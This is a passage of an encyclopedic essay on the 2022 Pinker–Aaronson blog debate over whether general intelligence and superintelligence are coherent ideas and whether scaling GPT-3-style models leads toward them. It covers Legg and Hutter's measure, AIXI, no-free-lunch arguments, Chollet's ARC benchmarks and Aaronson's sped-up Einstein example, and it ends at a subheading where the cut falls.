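# The Pinker–Aaronson debate of 2022 on superintelligence and AI scaling

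## Who debated what in 2022, and what prompted it?

The Pinker–Aaronson debate was an exchange of essays and comments about artificial intelligence on the blog *Shtetl-Optimized* in June and July 2022. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who works on language and has written several bestselling books. Scott Aaronson, who owns the blog, is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. They disagreed about whether "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to anything real, and about whether engineers would get closer to either by building larger versions of the AI models of the day, especially GPT-3.

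General intelligence here means a single capacity that serves many different goals in many different settings. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with that capacity, usually at about human breadth and level. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, gives a working description of AGI as a machine that could reason broadly, much as people do, without separate training for each task. Superintelligence is an intellect far above the best humans in nearly all areas that matter. Aaronson had no strict definition of it, but in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* he illustrated it with a being as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. The debate was partly about whether these ideas make sense at all.

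Aaronson came to the subject from outside, after some twenty years working on the theory of quantum computers. On 17 June 2022, ten days before the debate began, he announced in *OpenAI!* (Aaronson, 2022) that he was taking a year's leave to work at OpenAI, the company that made GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. His job there was to think about the theoretical foundations of AI safety, especially what his own field, the study of how much computation a problem requires, could contribute to making an AI do what people want. He admitted that he didn't know the answer. The leave was later extended, and in an interview with The Texas Orator (2024) he described himself as on leave for "a couple of years".

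### GPT-3

OpenAI first described GPT-3 in May 2020. It is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with 175 billion adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program takes passages that people have written, compares the network's prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To produce new text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, feeds the longer text back in and starts again.

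The network learns whatever grammar and facts about the world it has from its training text, without anyone writing them in. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts that text at around 500 billion tokens. GPT-3 was much like its predecessor, GPT-2, but about a hundred times larger. This is an example of scaling, which means making a model stronger by adding parameters, training data or computation. Researchers had already fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the way prediction improves with size, but these formulas don't show which mistakes will disappear.

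The results were startling by the standards of 2022. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. If a user put a few examples of a task into the prompt (the text the model continues), the model would often perform the task with no change to its parameters. Its makers reported some success at translation, unscrambling words and three-digit arithmetic, though no one had trained it specifically for these tasks.

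GPT-3 also made mistakes that a sensible adult would not make. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports 157 tests, mostly short stories for the model to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of bleach into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital, which is reasonable. When the story had grape juice instead of bleach, GPT-3 wrote, "You are now dead." In another story, a dining table is too wide for the living-room doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Some of its answers were good. When a sparrow had nested on a baker's sack of flour, GPT-3 wrote that the baker had to wait for the eggs to hatch.

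Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that the totals were essentially meaningless. They had designed the problems to be hard and had discarded those that a game running on a version of GPT-3 already handled well. Chance also strongly affected individual answers. Most prompts were run twice, once with the program always choosing the most probable token and once with some randomness. The answer with the sawn door came from the first setting. In the second, the host took the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success.

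### Marcus against Alexander

By 2022 newer versions of GPT-3 were available, and the argument was now about what such blunders showed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, had tried out DALL-E 2 and predicted that a slightly better language model would fix most of its mistakes. A reader replied that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and the two agreed to bet on it. In *My Bet*, Alexander said he was confident because he had seen the same pattern repeat. Somebody, usually Marcus, lists trivial tasks that an AI fails and concludes that they require true intelligence. A year or two later a bigger model of the same kind does them, and the critics find new tasks.

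Alexander tested this on Marcus's examples. A newer version of GPT-3 got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In its answers, the host took the legs off the table, and the person who drank the grape juice survived. Alexander wrote that Marcus might still be right that something essential was missing, but that none of the listed failures had identified it.

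In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that any given example had become more likely to come out right. To him, the underlying defect was that these systems had no cognitive model of the world, no inner representation of objects, people and causes that they could reason with, and more text only made them better at matching patterns of words. Davis also objected to the method. Alexander had rerun only the prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have detected prompts that only the new model got wrong. That is a real flaw when answers depend partly on luck, since some failures will turn into successes on a second try even if nothing has improved. Davis went through the full set of questions from 2020 and found a much smaller gain, with some answers getting worse.

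Marcus then offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to the still unreleased GPT-4, he and Davis could find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, but he rejected the inference that because models fail now, they always will. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* sets out a rough series. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and reasoned badly; GPT-3 had about a hundred billion and reasoned less badly; the human brain might have the equivalent of a hundred trillion, a figure Alexander himself called irresponsible. The series gives no reason to think that improvement must stop short of the human level, but it doesn't guarantee that models will get there.

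Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child proves very little, but the comparison raises an awkward question for Marcus, because a five-year-old who fails such questions isn't missing a part of the brain that adults have. Alexander suspected that pattern-matching turns into modelling the world when there is enough of it, and put his confidence in this at close to 50-50.

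Both men then gave probabilities. Alexander thought it 66% likely that by 2030 some language model based on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He thought it 40% likely that AGI would arrive without another "paradigm shift", meaning a change in basic method. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance that the field needed such a shift at 90%, against the 60% that Alexander's figure implied. He also thought it 80% likely that symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to stored propositions, would be necessary. Alexander's figure for that came to 34%. Marcus protested that he had never claimed to have proved anything. He said the failures were evidence and, after so much spending on large models, reason enough to look at alternatives.

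### From emails to essays

Aaronson had already shared his access to DALL-E 2 with Marcus and Davis, who had none of their own, and had pressed Marcus to name tasks that even a "GPT-10" would do poorly if it contained no new ideas. Marcus promised to post a video admitting that he was wrong if a model just like GPT-3 but bigger could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell people when to laugh.

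Aaronson, Alexander, Marcus, Davis, Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, were also discussing the question privately by email. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, reported that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, and the other four by its blunders. Hofstadter, though, also said that the future power of such systems terrified him. Marcus, a fellow sceptic, had done his dissertation work with Pinker. At some point Pinker wrote up his thoughts and asked whether Aaronson or Alexander would like to publish them.

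Aaronson did so on 27 June 2022, in a post that contains Pinker's essay, his own response and Pinker's reply to it. The first of the post's 302 comments is Aaronson's answer to that reply. Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's who had written for the blog before, then published her own response. Pinker had defended *g*, the statistical factor that sums up people's tendency to do well on many mental tests if they do well on one. Constantin asked whether this defence committed him to the idea of an intelligence that could exceed the human range. Aaronson passed the question on. Pinker's answer, "Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence", appeared with Aaronson's reply on 21 July and drew another 285 comments. That second thread contains some of the most useful material, because in two of its earliest comments Aaronson quoted further messages from Pinker and answered them.

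### Pinker's two questions

Pinker's essay opens with the dispute between Marcus and Alexander over whether bigger models would stop blundering, and whether critics who kept finding new blunders would just be moving the goalposts. He thought people were conflating two questions. The question for cognitive science is whether humans think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The question for engineering is whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI, or whether it needs different mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and a means of reasoning from it. The questions are related, since a model that can't do what people do with language is a poor theory of how people do it, and a blunder may point to a mechanism that the model lacks. But they can have different answers, because AI could work well without working like a human mind, just as an airplane flies without working like a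 bird.

Pinker answered no to the first question, and the blunders were only part of his case. He put GPT-3's training text at half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children "get pretty good after 3 years". *Multimodal Deep Learning* gives a figure of around 6 million words a year for what an average young American child hears, which comes to 18 million over three years. Even allowing for many tokens being shorter than words, GPT-3's training text was roughly 20,000 times as large.

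Children, unlike GPT-3, also need to be among people and things to learn language. Pinker noted that hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up speech from radio and television, and that baby talk looks nothing like the output of a half-trained GPT. Finally, he argued that people use language to express their intentions and understand those of others in all sorts of situations, while GPT-3 extrapolates text, which people are not especially good at. Its designers had given it no way to take in or output an intention as such.

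Aaronson did not dispute any of this in his response. It is evidence about how people work, and by Pinker's own comparison with airplanes, it does not settle how capable a machine that works differently might become.

The two men disagreed on the engineering question of whether scaling leads to AGI. Pinker thought the question was probably ill-conceived, because he considered "general intelligence" in the sense AGI requires to be meaningless. He saw intelligence as a collection of specific mechanisms, such as search or pattern-matching, and not as a substance that a larger model contains more of. Each mechanism serves particular goals, and its makeup determines what it can and cannot do. He expected "just better and better gadgets", and held that GPT would not be approaching AGI merely because it had stopped making silly mistakes.

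Aaronson admitted that he could define neither general intelligence nor superintelligence. He thought he didn't need to, because one can describe things an AI might do that would lead almost anyone to call it superintelligent, and whether anyone can build such an AI is then an engineering question, to be settled by trying. He said that building one might take millennia and that the progress so far might amount to nothing, but he expected people to know far more by the end of the decade, as companies kept enlarging and adjusting their language models.

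## Can general intelligence be defined?

Pinker's case against "general intelligence", in his essay in Aaronson's first post, is an argument in five steps:

1. The usual descriptions of AGI fail. Some are circular, since "smarter than humans in every way" leaves open what "smarter" means. Others are mystical, and amount to a power to know everything and solve any problem.
2. Defined by how it works, intelligence is roughly "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By using information, Pinker meant carrying out computations that reflect the laws of the world: logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.
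3. What counts as intelligent therefore depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy can be intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to lose on purpose. It can be smart under the rules of the NBA, the American professional league, and stupid under college rules.
4. Goals come from outside, because a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself. Something has to build it into the system, as natural selection did with humans. And no physical system knows all the laws of its world, down to the last flap of a butterfly's wing.
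5. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no single one that is good for all of them.

Pinker concluded from this that engineers should build the best possible translator, driverless car or protein-folding predictor, and that it should not matter if the best automated driver makes a poor babysitter.

The first step overlooks some definitions of AGI that are neither circular nor mystical. In the comments on the essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested "useful general intelligence", meaning a system that would be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, starting with those that people can do remotely. Someone still has to choose the professions, but the definition is clear enough to test a system against. The last step has a more important problem.

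### One player, many strategies

Another commenter, Andrew Gauthier, objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A strategy that suits NBA rules may fail under college rules, but a good player can learn both sets of rules and devise a strategy for each. Pursuing two goals under two sets of rules may require four strategies, and one player can devise all four. The same player can also drive a car, translate, empty a dishwasher and look after children, though not all equally well.

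If this is right, Pinker can get from many strategies to many intelligences only by showing that whatever makes a system good at finding strategies in one setting is of little use in others. The fourth step doesn't show this. If no system knows everything, then no system is perfect everywhere, but a system could still be good at many things. It also doesn't matter that goals come from outside, since a taxi driver can use the same abilities to reach whatever destination each passenger chooses.

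Gauthier also thought that narrow goals might require broad abilities. A machine that had learned only to empty dishwashers would fail if a cat sat on the counter, a child stood in front of the door or the sprinklers went off. A machine with a fuller model of the world would handle these situations. This is a guess about engineering, but it reverses Pinker's conclusion, because the machine best at emptying dishwashers might need much of the knowledge that babysitting requires.

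Pinker believed something like the missing premise, since he thought of intelligence as a set of mechanisms and not a quantity. In his July essay on Aaronson's blog, he listed several, including error back-propagation, and objected to "melting all these mechanisms into a global variable called 'intelligence'". In a message that Aaronson quoted in the comments, Pinker added that AI's recent successes had come from ingenuity directed at particular problems. His conclusion follows if every mechanism serves only a narrow range of goals.

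But a mechanism need not be narrow. Back-propagation, which is on Pinker's list, works out how to adjust each parameter of a neural network to reduce the network's errors. It works the same way whatever the errors are about, and engineers use it to train networks that translate, recognise faces or predict protein shapes. Aaronson's example was the computer. He imagined a 19th-century sceptic asking what could be gained by bundling music, messages, calendars and difficult calculations into one device, as if a single "superpower" lay behind them all. A computer's specific makeup determines what it can do, yet it can do an enormous variety of things. We can call intelligence a mechanism without knowing whether it is similarly versatile.

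Mateus Araújo, also in the comments, thought that people were proof enough of general intelligence, since they evolved to hunt and gather and yet build particle accelerators and study prime numbers. Nick Nolan drew the opposite conclusion from human abilities. He cited the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who in his summary traces human thought to five limited abilities: reasoning about objects, agents, numbers, geometry and social relations. Outside these, Nolan wrote, people slow down, stumble and need aids such as writing. The two descriptions are compatible, because people can learn things that evolution never prepared them for but learn some of them much more easily than others. Generality of this kind comes in degrees, so a way of measuring it would help.

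### Legg and Hutter's measure

Pinker wrote that no logician had ever outlined a normative model of general intelligence, an account of what an ideally intelligent system would do. That was at best an overstatement. In reply, the commenter John Lawrence Aspden pointed to AIXI, a model of an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had published in 2000. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter derived a measure of intelligence from the same theory. Legg also addressed these questions in his 2008 doctoral thesis and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind.

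Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Pinker's definition is similar, but it refers to a goal in an environment rather than many goals in many environments. Legg and Hutter wanted to capture flexibility. For example, if someone changed the rules of chess, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its programmers reprogrammed it.

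To make the definition exact, Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that exchange signals in turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible. The environment therefore sets the goal, which fits Pinker's point that goals come from outside. For example, one environment can reward winning at basketball while another rewards losing. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, even those that involve chance, as long as the total reward can't exceed 1.

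There are infinitely many such environments, so a measure can't give them all the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

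The simplicity of an environment depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a very high $K$, because there is no pattern that would allow a shorter description. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment $\mu$ has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

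$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment $\mu$, and $E$ is the set of all permitted environments.

Suppose there were only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program is 3 bits long and a board game whose shortest program is 10 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist agent plays the board game perfectly but earns nothing at guessing, while a generalist is fairly good at both.

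| Agent | Reward in guessing game (weight 1/8) | Reward in board game (weight 1/1,024) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 0.075 |

The generalist scores about 77 times as high. Deep Blue gets a very low score for the same reason. Legg and Hutter ranked it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since such a program can exploit some regularity in almost any environment. They thought it possible that humans wouldn't score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses. So the measure covers something wider than AGI, which people usually define by the breadth of human abilities.

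AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on this measure of intelligence, so it gives "superintelligence" at least one exact meaning. At each turn, it weights every environment by how simple the environment is and how well it fits what has happened so far. For each available action, AIXI calculates the future reward it could expect in each environment if it kept choosing as well as possible, and averages these rewards using the weights. It then takes the action with the highest average.

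Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate $K$. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, one would run programs in order of length until the output appeared. But some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them in advance. If a longer program produces the output while a shorter one is still running, the shorter one might yet produce it too, so we may never know which is the shortest that does. For the same reason, no computer can calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

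Legg and Hutter didn't regard this as a fault in a definition. They compared their definition to that of a random sequence, which is a sequence with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of tests. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

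Legg and Hutter also define intelligence without regard to how an agent works, so an impossibly large look-up table would count as intelligent if it performed well enough. Pinker wanted a definition in terms of mechanism, which they don't provide. They specify what a generally intelligent system should achieve, and AIXI is a recipe for achieving it with unlimited computation. They leave open how a system that people could build would work.

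### Which environments count?

The measure has a deeper problem than being impossible to compute. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on the choice of reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This choice matters little when people use $K$ to measure the complexity of long strings. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine adds at most a constant number of bits.

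But a constant number of bits can change the ranking of agents. On a reference machine where the board game has the 3-bit program and the guessing game the 10-bit one, the specialist now scores 0.125 and the generalist about 0.051.

Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of reference machine could affect rankings, but expected it to make little difference for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the machine is constrained in some way. Hutter in effect criticised his own theory in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a different reference machine from the measure. The paper also proved that any behaviour a computer could carry out, including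 doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

One of their proofs uses an environment in which the agent's first action determines all its later reward. The agent gets no reward if it makes the move AIXI would make, and full reward otherwise. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight, so that AIXI, which still uses its original machine, scores almost nothing.

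In another proof, AIXI itself uses the strange reference machine, which makes it assign a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed routine but cuts off all reward forever if the agent departs from it. As long as the routine promises a little reward, AIXI follows it and never discovers that the threat was empty. A system that only predicts would recover from such a bad start because it sees what happens next whatever it has guessed, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it does.

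Leike and Hutter called these reference machines unnatural, but another researcher had already tried and failed to identify the natural ones. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". Criticism has also come from decision theory, the study of rational choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the formula.

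These results partly support Pinker. Mathematics alone does not provide a single scale for ranking every possible mind, because someone has to decide which environments count and how much weight each one gets. But once they have decided, one agent may do well across the whole collection, so it doesn't follow that each environment needs its own intelligence. The choice is also less arbitrary in practice than in the proofs, because the environments people care about all belong to the same world.

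### The no-free-lunch theorem

Nolan also brought the no-free-lunch theorem into the debate, although Pinker himself had not used it. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved it in the 1990s, showing that every method of learning from examples does equally well on examples it hasn't seen, if one averages over all possible problems and gives each the same weight.

For example, suppose three objects each have a label of 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees that the first two labels are both 1 and has to guess the third. Only two labellings fit what the learner has seen, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 1, 1. Whether the learner guesses that the pattern will continue or break, the guess is right in one of the two. The same is true whatever the first two labels are, so any method of guessing is right in exactly four of the eight cases. More examples don't help. Even after a thousand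 labels that are all 1, the next label is 0 in half of the labellings that fit and 1 in the other half.

Aaronson did not accept that the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that is generally good at learning. He said that in 25 years in computer science he must have heard the theorem brought up at least 50 times, and that it had never shed any light on the matter at hand. The average over all labellings describes a world in which every fact is decided by a coin toss, where brains would be as useless as neural networks. The real world has a great deal of structure, and a learning method is good if it exploits that structure well. Aaronson added that this could be formalised by favouring simple environments, as Legg does in his thesis, but that the point holds without the formalism. His reply therefore doesn't depend on finding the right reference machine.

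Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues gave evidence for the same reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Almost all possible datasets are patternless. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter is less than one in 500,000. But in most of the real datasets they tried, Goldblum and colleagues could compress the labels to well below the length that random labels would need.

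They then tested whether a learner designed for one kind of data could handle another. They took tables of numbers on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per number, and trained a small network of a type designed for photographs. The network's design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, as they usually are in a photograph, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. The network still predicted well, and its general preference for simple solutions explained almost all of its success.

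GPT-3 has a similar bias toward simplicity. When Goldblum and colleagues gave it number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex. The bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random parameters, assigned higher probability to simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models.

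Their experiments show that one kind of learner can do well on many different problems, but not that one learner is best at all of them. They also cite a related theorem, which still holds, that for every learner there is some task at which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. They also note that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, fail at some simple problems with a nested structure, partly because they use only a limited amount of computation on each input. A perfect all-purpose learner is therefore impossible, but Aaronson had never asked for one, and had said that the superintelligences he imagined would not be able to optimise arbitrary goals.

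### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI had much the same argument in public. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. For example, he said humans are bad at chess because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible continuations.

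Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning. But brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, he wrote, and in theory such a system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

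Hassabis was right to separate general from universal intelligence, and Pinker's fifth step fails because it doesn't make that distinction. Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is weaker. A laptop without software is also approximately a Turing machine, but it isn't intelligent. It could run a program that solves a given problem, but that doesn't mean it could find the program. Intelligence depends on how much a system can learn with the time and data it actually has.

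Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made a similar reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans, with their finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true but proves little, since almost all possible problems are patternless and nobody would want to solve them. Chess is a better example for their purpose, because it has plenty of structure and humans are still limited at it even after a lifetime of practice. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player in history, but they point out that he is good only by human standards, as it's now fairly easy to write a program that plays much better.

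### A general capacity under another name?

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to give up AGI as its goal. In their view, a goal should be feasible, consistent and measurable, and every popular definition of AGI fails on at least one count. They consider definitions that use human abilities as the standard inconsistent, because human abilities aren't really general. OpenAI's definition, based on systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing set of tests.

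Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. They argue that a system with finite energy would have next to nothing for each task if it had to spread that energy over infinitely many. That would be a good objection to a measure that weighted all tasks equally. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the weights shrink so fast that a finite number of environments accounts for almost the whole score, and Leike and Hutter proved that a computable agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their proof relies on a gigantic look-up table, so the goal is still hopelessly impractical, though not for the reason Goldfeder and colleagues give.

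They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system has it if it can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They don't define usefulness, and say their case doesn't depend on any particular definition.

They expect the best results to come from specialisation. Their example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made dramatic progress in predicting protein structures by focusing on that task alone. Training one network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same parameters, so their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. Pinker had made a similar point about drivers and babysitters.

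They say their definition is closest to that of the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet contrasts intelligence as a collection of skills for particular tasks with intelligence as a general ability to learn. He prefers the second idea, and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Judging this efficiency requires considering the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, how much knowledge its designers built in, and how much practice it has had. If one program plays a new game well after ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent, provided that its designers had not given it a head start. In a remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Chollet calls intelligence a process and skill its output.

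Unlike Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues object to measuring progress against humans and refuse to call this ability general. Chollet had written that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms.

Their own proposal still includes a general capacity to learn. A system that could learn to beat humans at any human task would have one capacity that served many goals in many settings, which is what general intelligence means in this debate. They have dropped the demands that the system be able to learn anything computable and that it be able to do everything from the start, but neither is essential to the idea. Few people would deny that a student has general ability just because she can't yet practise both law and surgery.

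Specialisation doesn't remove the general capacity either, since something has to produce the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system might match a specialist at protein folding if it developed specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. They also doubt that one architecture will be enough, and compare the brain to "a system of systems". The ability to learn might then belong to a collection of different mechanisms rather than to any one of them. Pinker could accept that, but he would find it harder to accept speed of learning as the measure, because it is a quantity that a system can have more or less of.

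A system may learn quickly in one field and slowly in another, so it may not make sense to speak of a single speed of learning. Any overall figure depends on which tasks go into it. This problem also applies to Chollet's own ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of abstract puzzles that are easy for humans and that a system can't solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second version of the benchmark.

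The third version comes closer to measuring learning itself. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it puts a system into interactive environments it has never seen and compares the number of actions it needs to solve them with the number humans need. An AI passes if it is at least as efficient as humans on average across all the hidden environments. This makes adaptability measurable, as Goldfeder and colleagues wanted, though only relative to humans. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure a talent for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. A system could become as quick as people at learning unfamiliar games and still be slow to learn bookkeeping or a new language. The definition can't rule this out, so researchers would have to test whether systems that learn quickly in one field also learn quickly in others.

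## What does the example of a sped-up Einstein show?

Aaronson couldn't define superintelligence, but he thought he could describe an example. He expected almost everyone to call an AI superintelligent if it could say whatever Albert Einstein would have said in any situation, while thinking a thousand times faster. The example takes abilities that Einstein certainly had and changes only their speed, so it doesn't need a scale of intelligence or a list of environments.

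Aaronson made the argument in his first response to Pinker. It assumes that thinking is a kind of computation, a view Pinker had defended in his own books. A computer could then in principle reproduce Einstein's thinking by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the same simulation faster. At a thousand times Einstein's speed, a year of his thinking would take just under nine hours, and ten years would take less than four days. Given all the physics Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would therefore discover special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time, within hours, and general relativity, his 1915 theory of gravity, a few days later. After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking in peak condition.

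Aaronson gave his simulated Einstein a comfortable study and contact with living physicists. Einstein could suggest experiments to them, though the wait for results would feel very long to him. Aaronson added simulations of von Neumann, the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, the novelist Jane Austen and Pinker himself. They would all think a thousand times faster than the originals, and could talk to thousands of copies of themselves and of other scientists and artists. Aaronson thought these minds would quickly dominate intellectual life, leaving ordinary humans little to do except understand their ideas and carry them out.

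The example is meant to show only that something would count as superintelligence. Aaronson left open whether anyone could build it. Nobody has a map of Einstein's brain detailed enough to copy it, partly because the pathologist who removed the brain used warm formaldehyde instead of cold. Aaronson didn't expect AGI to come from copying brains anyway.

So Pinker was right, but missed the point, when he replied that AI wasn't heading towards a simulated Einstein. He noted that nobody was mapping Einstein's neural connections, and that Einstein thought by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations, which is not how neural networks work. This would be a good reply to someone who used the example as evidence that bigger versions of GPT-3 would become superintelligent, but Aaronson didn't use it that way.

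Pinker also complained that the example put off defining superintelligence. If intelligence is a collection of mechanisms, he argued, it isn't clear that running Einstein's faster would produce anything that deserves the name. But the example is compatible with that view of intelligence. Einstein's brain can be a collection of mechanisms, each good for particular things, and the simulation would still run them faster, even if intelligence isn't a quantity. How much the extra speed would achieve remains in dispute.

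### Could a computer simulate Einstein?

Some commenters doubted the first step. Bill Benzon pointed out that more than 100 chemicals help carry signals between neurons, and that a simulation might have to get their levels right at every connection. Aaronson agreed that this sounded "horrendous" and added that the simulation would also need the glands, the rest of the body and an environment for Einstein to live in. These problems make the simulation hard to build, but to show that it is impossible in principle, someone would have to identify something in the brain that no computer can simulate.

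Aaronson thought the physicist Roger Penrose was nearly alone in having tried. Penrose argues that human mathematicians have insights that no computer program could have. He believes the brain produces these insights through undiscovered physics in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. In Aaronson's view, one must either accept something of this kind or admit that a digital computer could in principle be superintelligent, and "there is no third option". This is fair as a claim about simulating Einstein, and few physicists or neuroscientists accept Penrose's proposal. But on superintelligence there is a third option, which is to accept that a computer could simulate Einstein and a thousand other geniuses and still deny that the result would be superintelligent.

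Another commenter objected that small errors in the simulation's starting state would grow, so the simulation would drift away from the real Einstein. This is probably true, but it doesn't weaken the argument, because the simulation only needs to have thoughts of the same quality as Einstein's. The real Einstein would also have had different thoughts if he had slept badly or missed a conversation.

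James Cross raised the familiar objection that simulated rain isn't wet. Aaronson replied with a remark from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook that simulated multiplication is still multiplication. It is hard to say whether consciousness is more like rain or multiplication, but the example doesn't depend on the answer, because people could use a simulated physicist's theory of gravity whether or not the simulation felt anything.

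Cross had a better objection to the idea of giving an AI all the physics of 1904. At 16, Einstein had imagined moving at the speed of light while holding a mirror, and had wondered whether he would see his reflection. To have that idea, he needed to know what it is like to have a body and look in a mirror, besides what was in physics papers. This is a real difficulty for an AI that learns only from physics texts. A simulation of the adult Einstein would avoid it, because it would have his memories, including the memory of having that idea.

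### Einstein's weaker subjects

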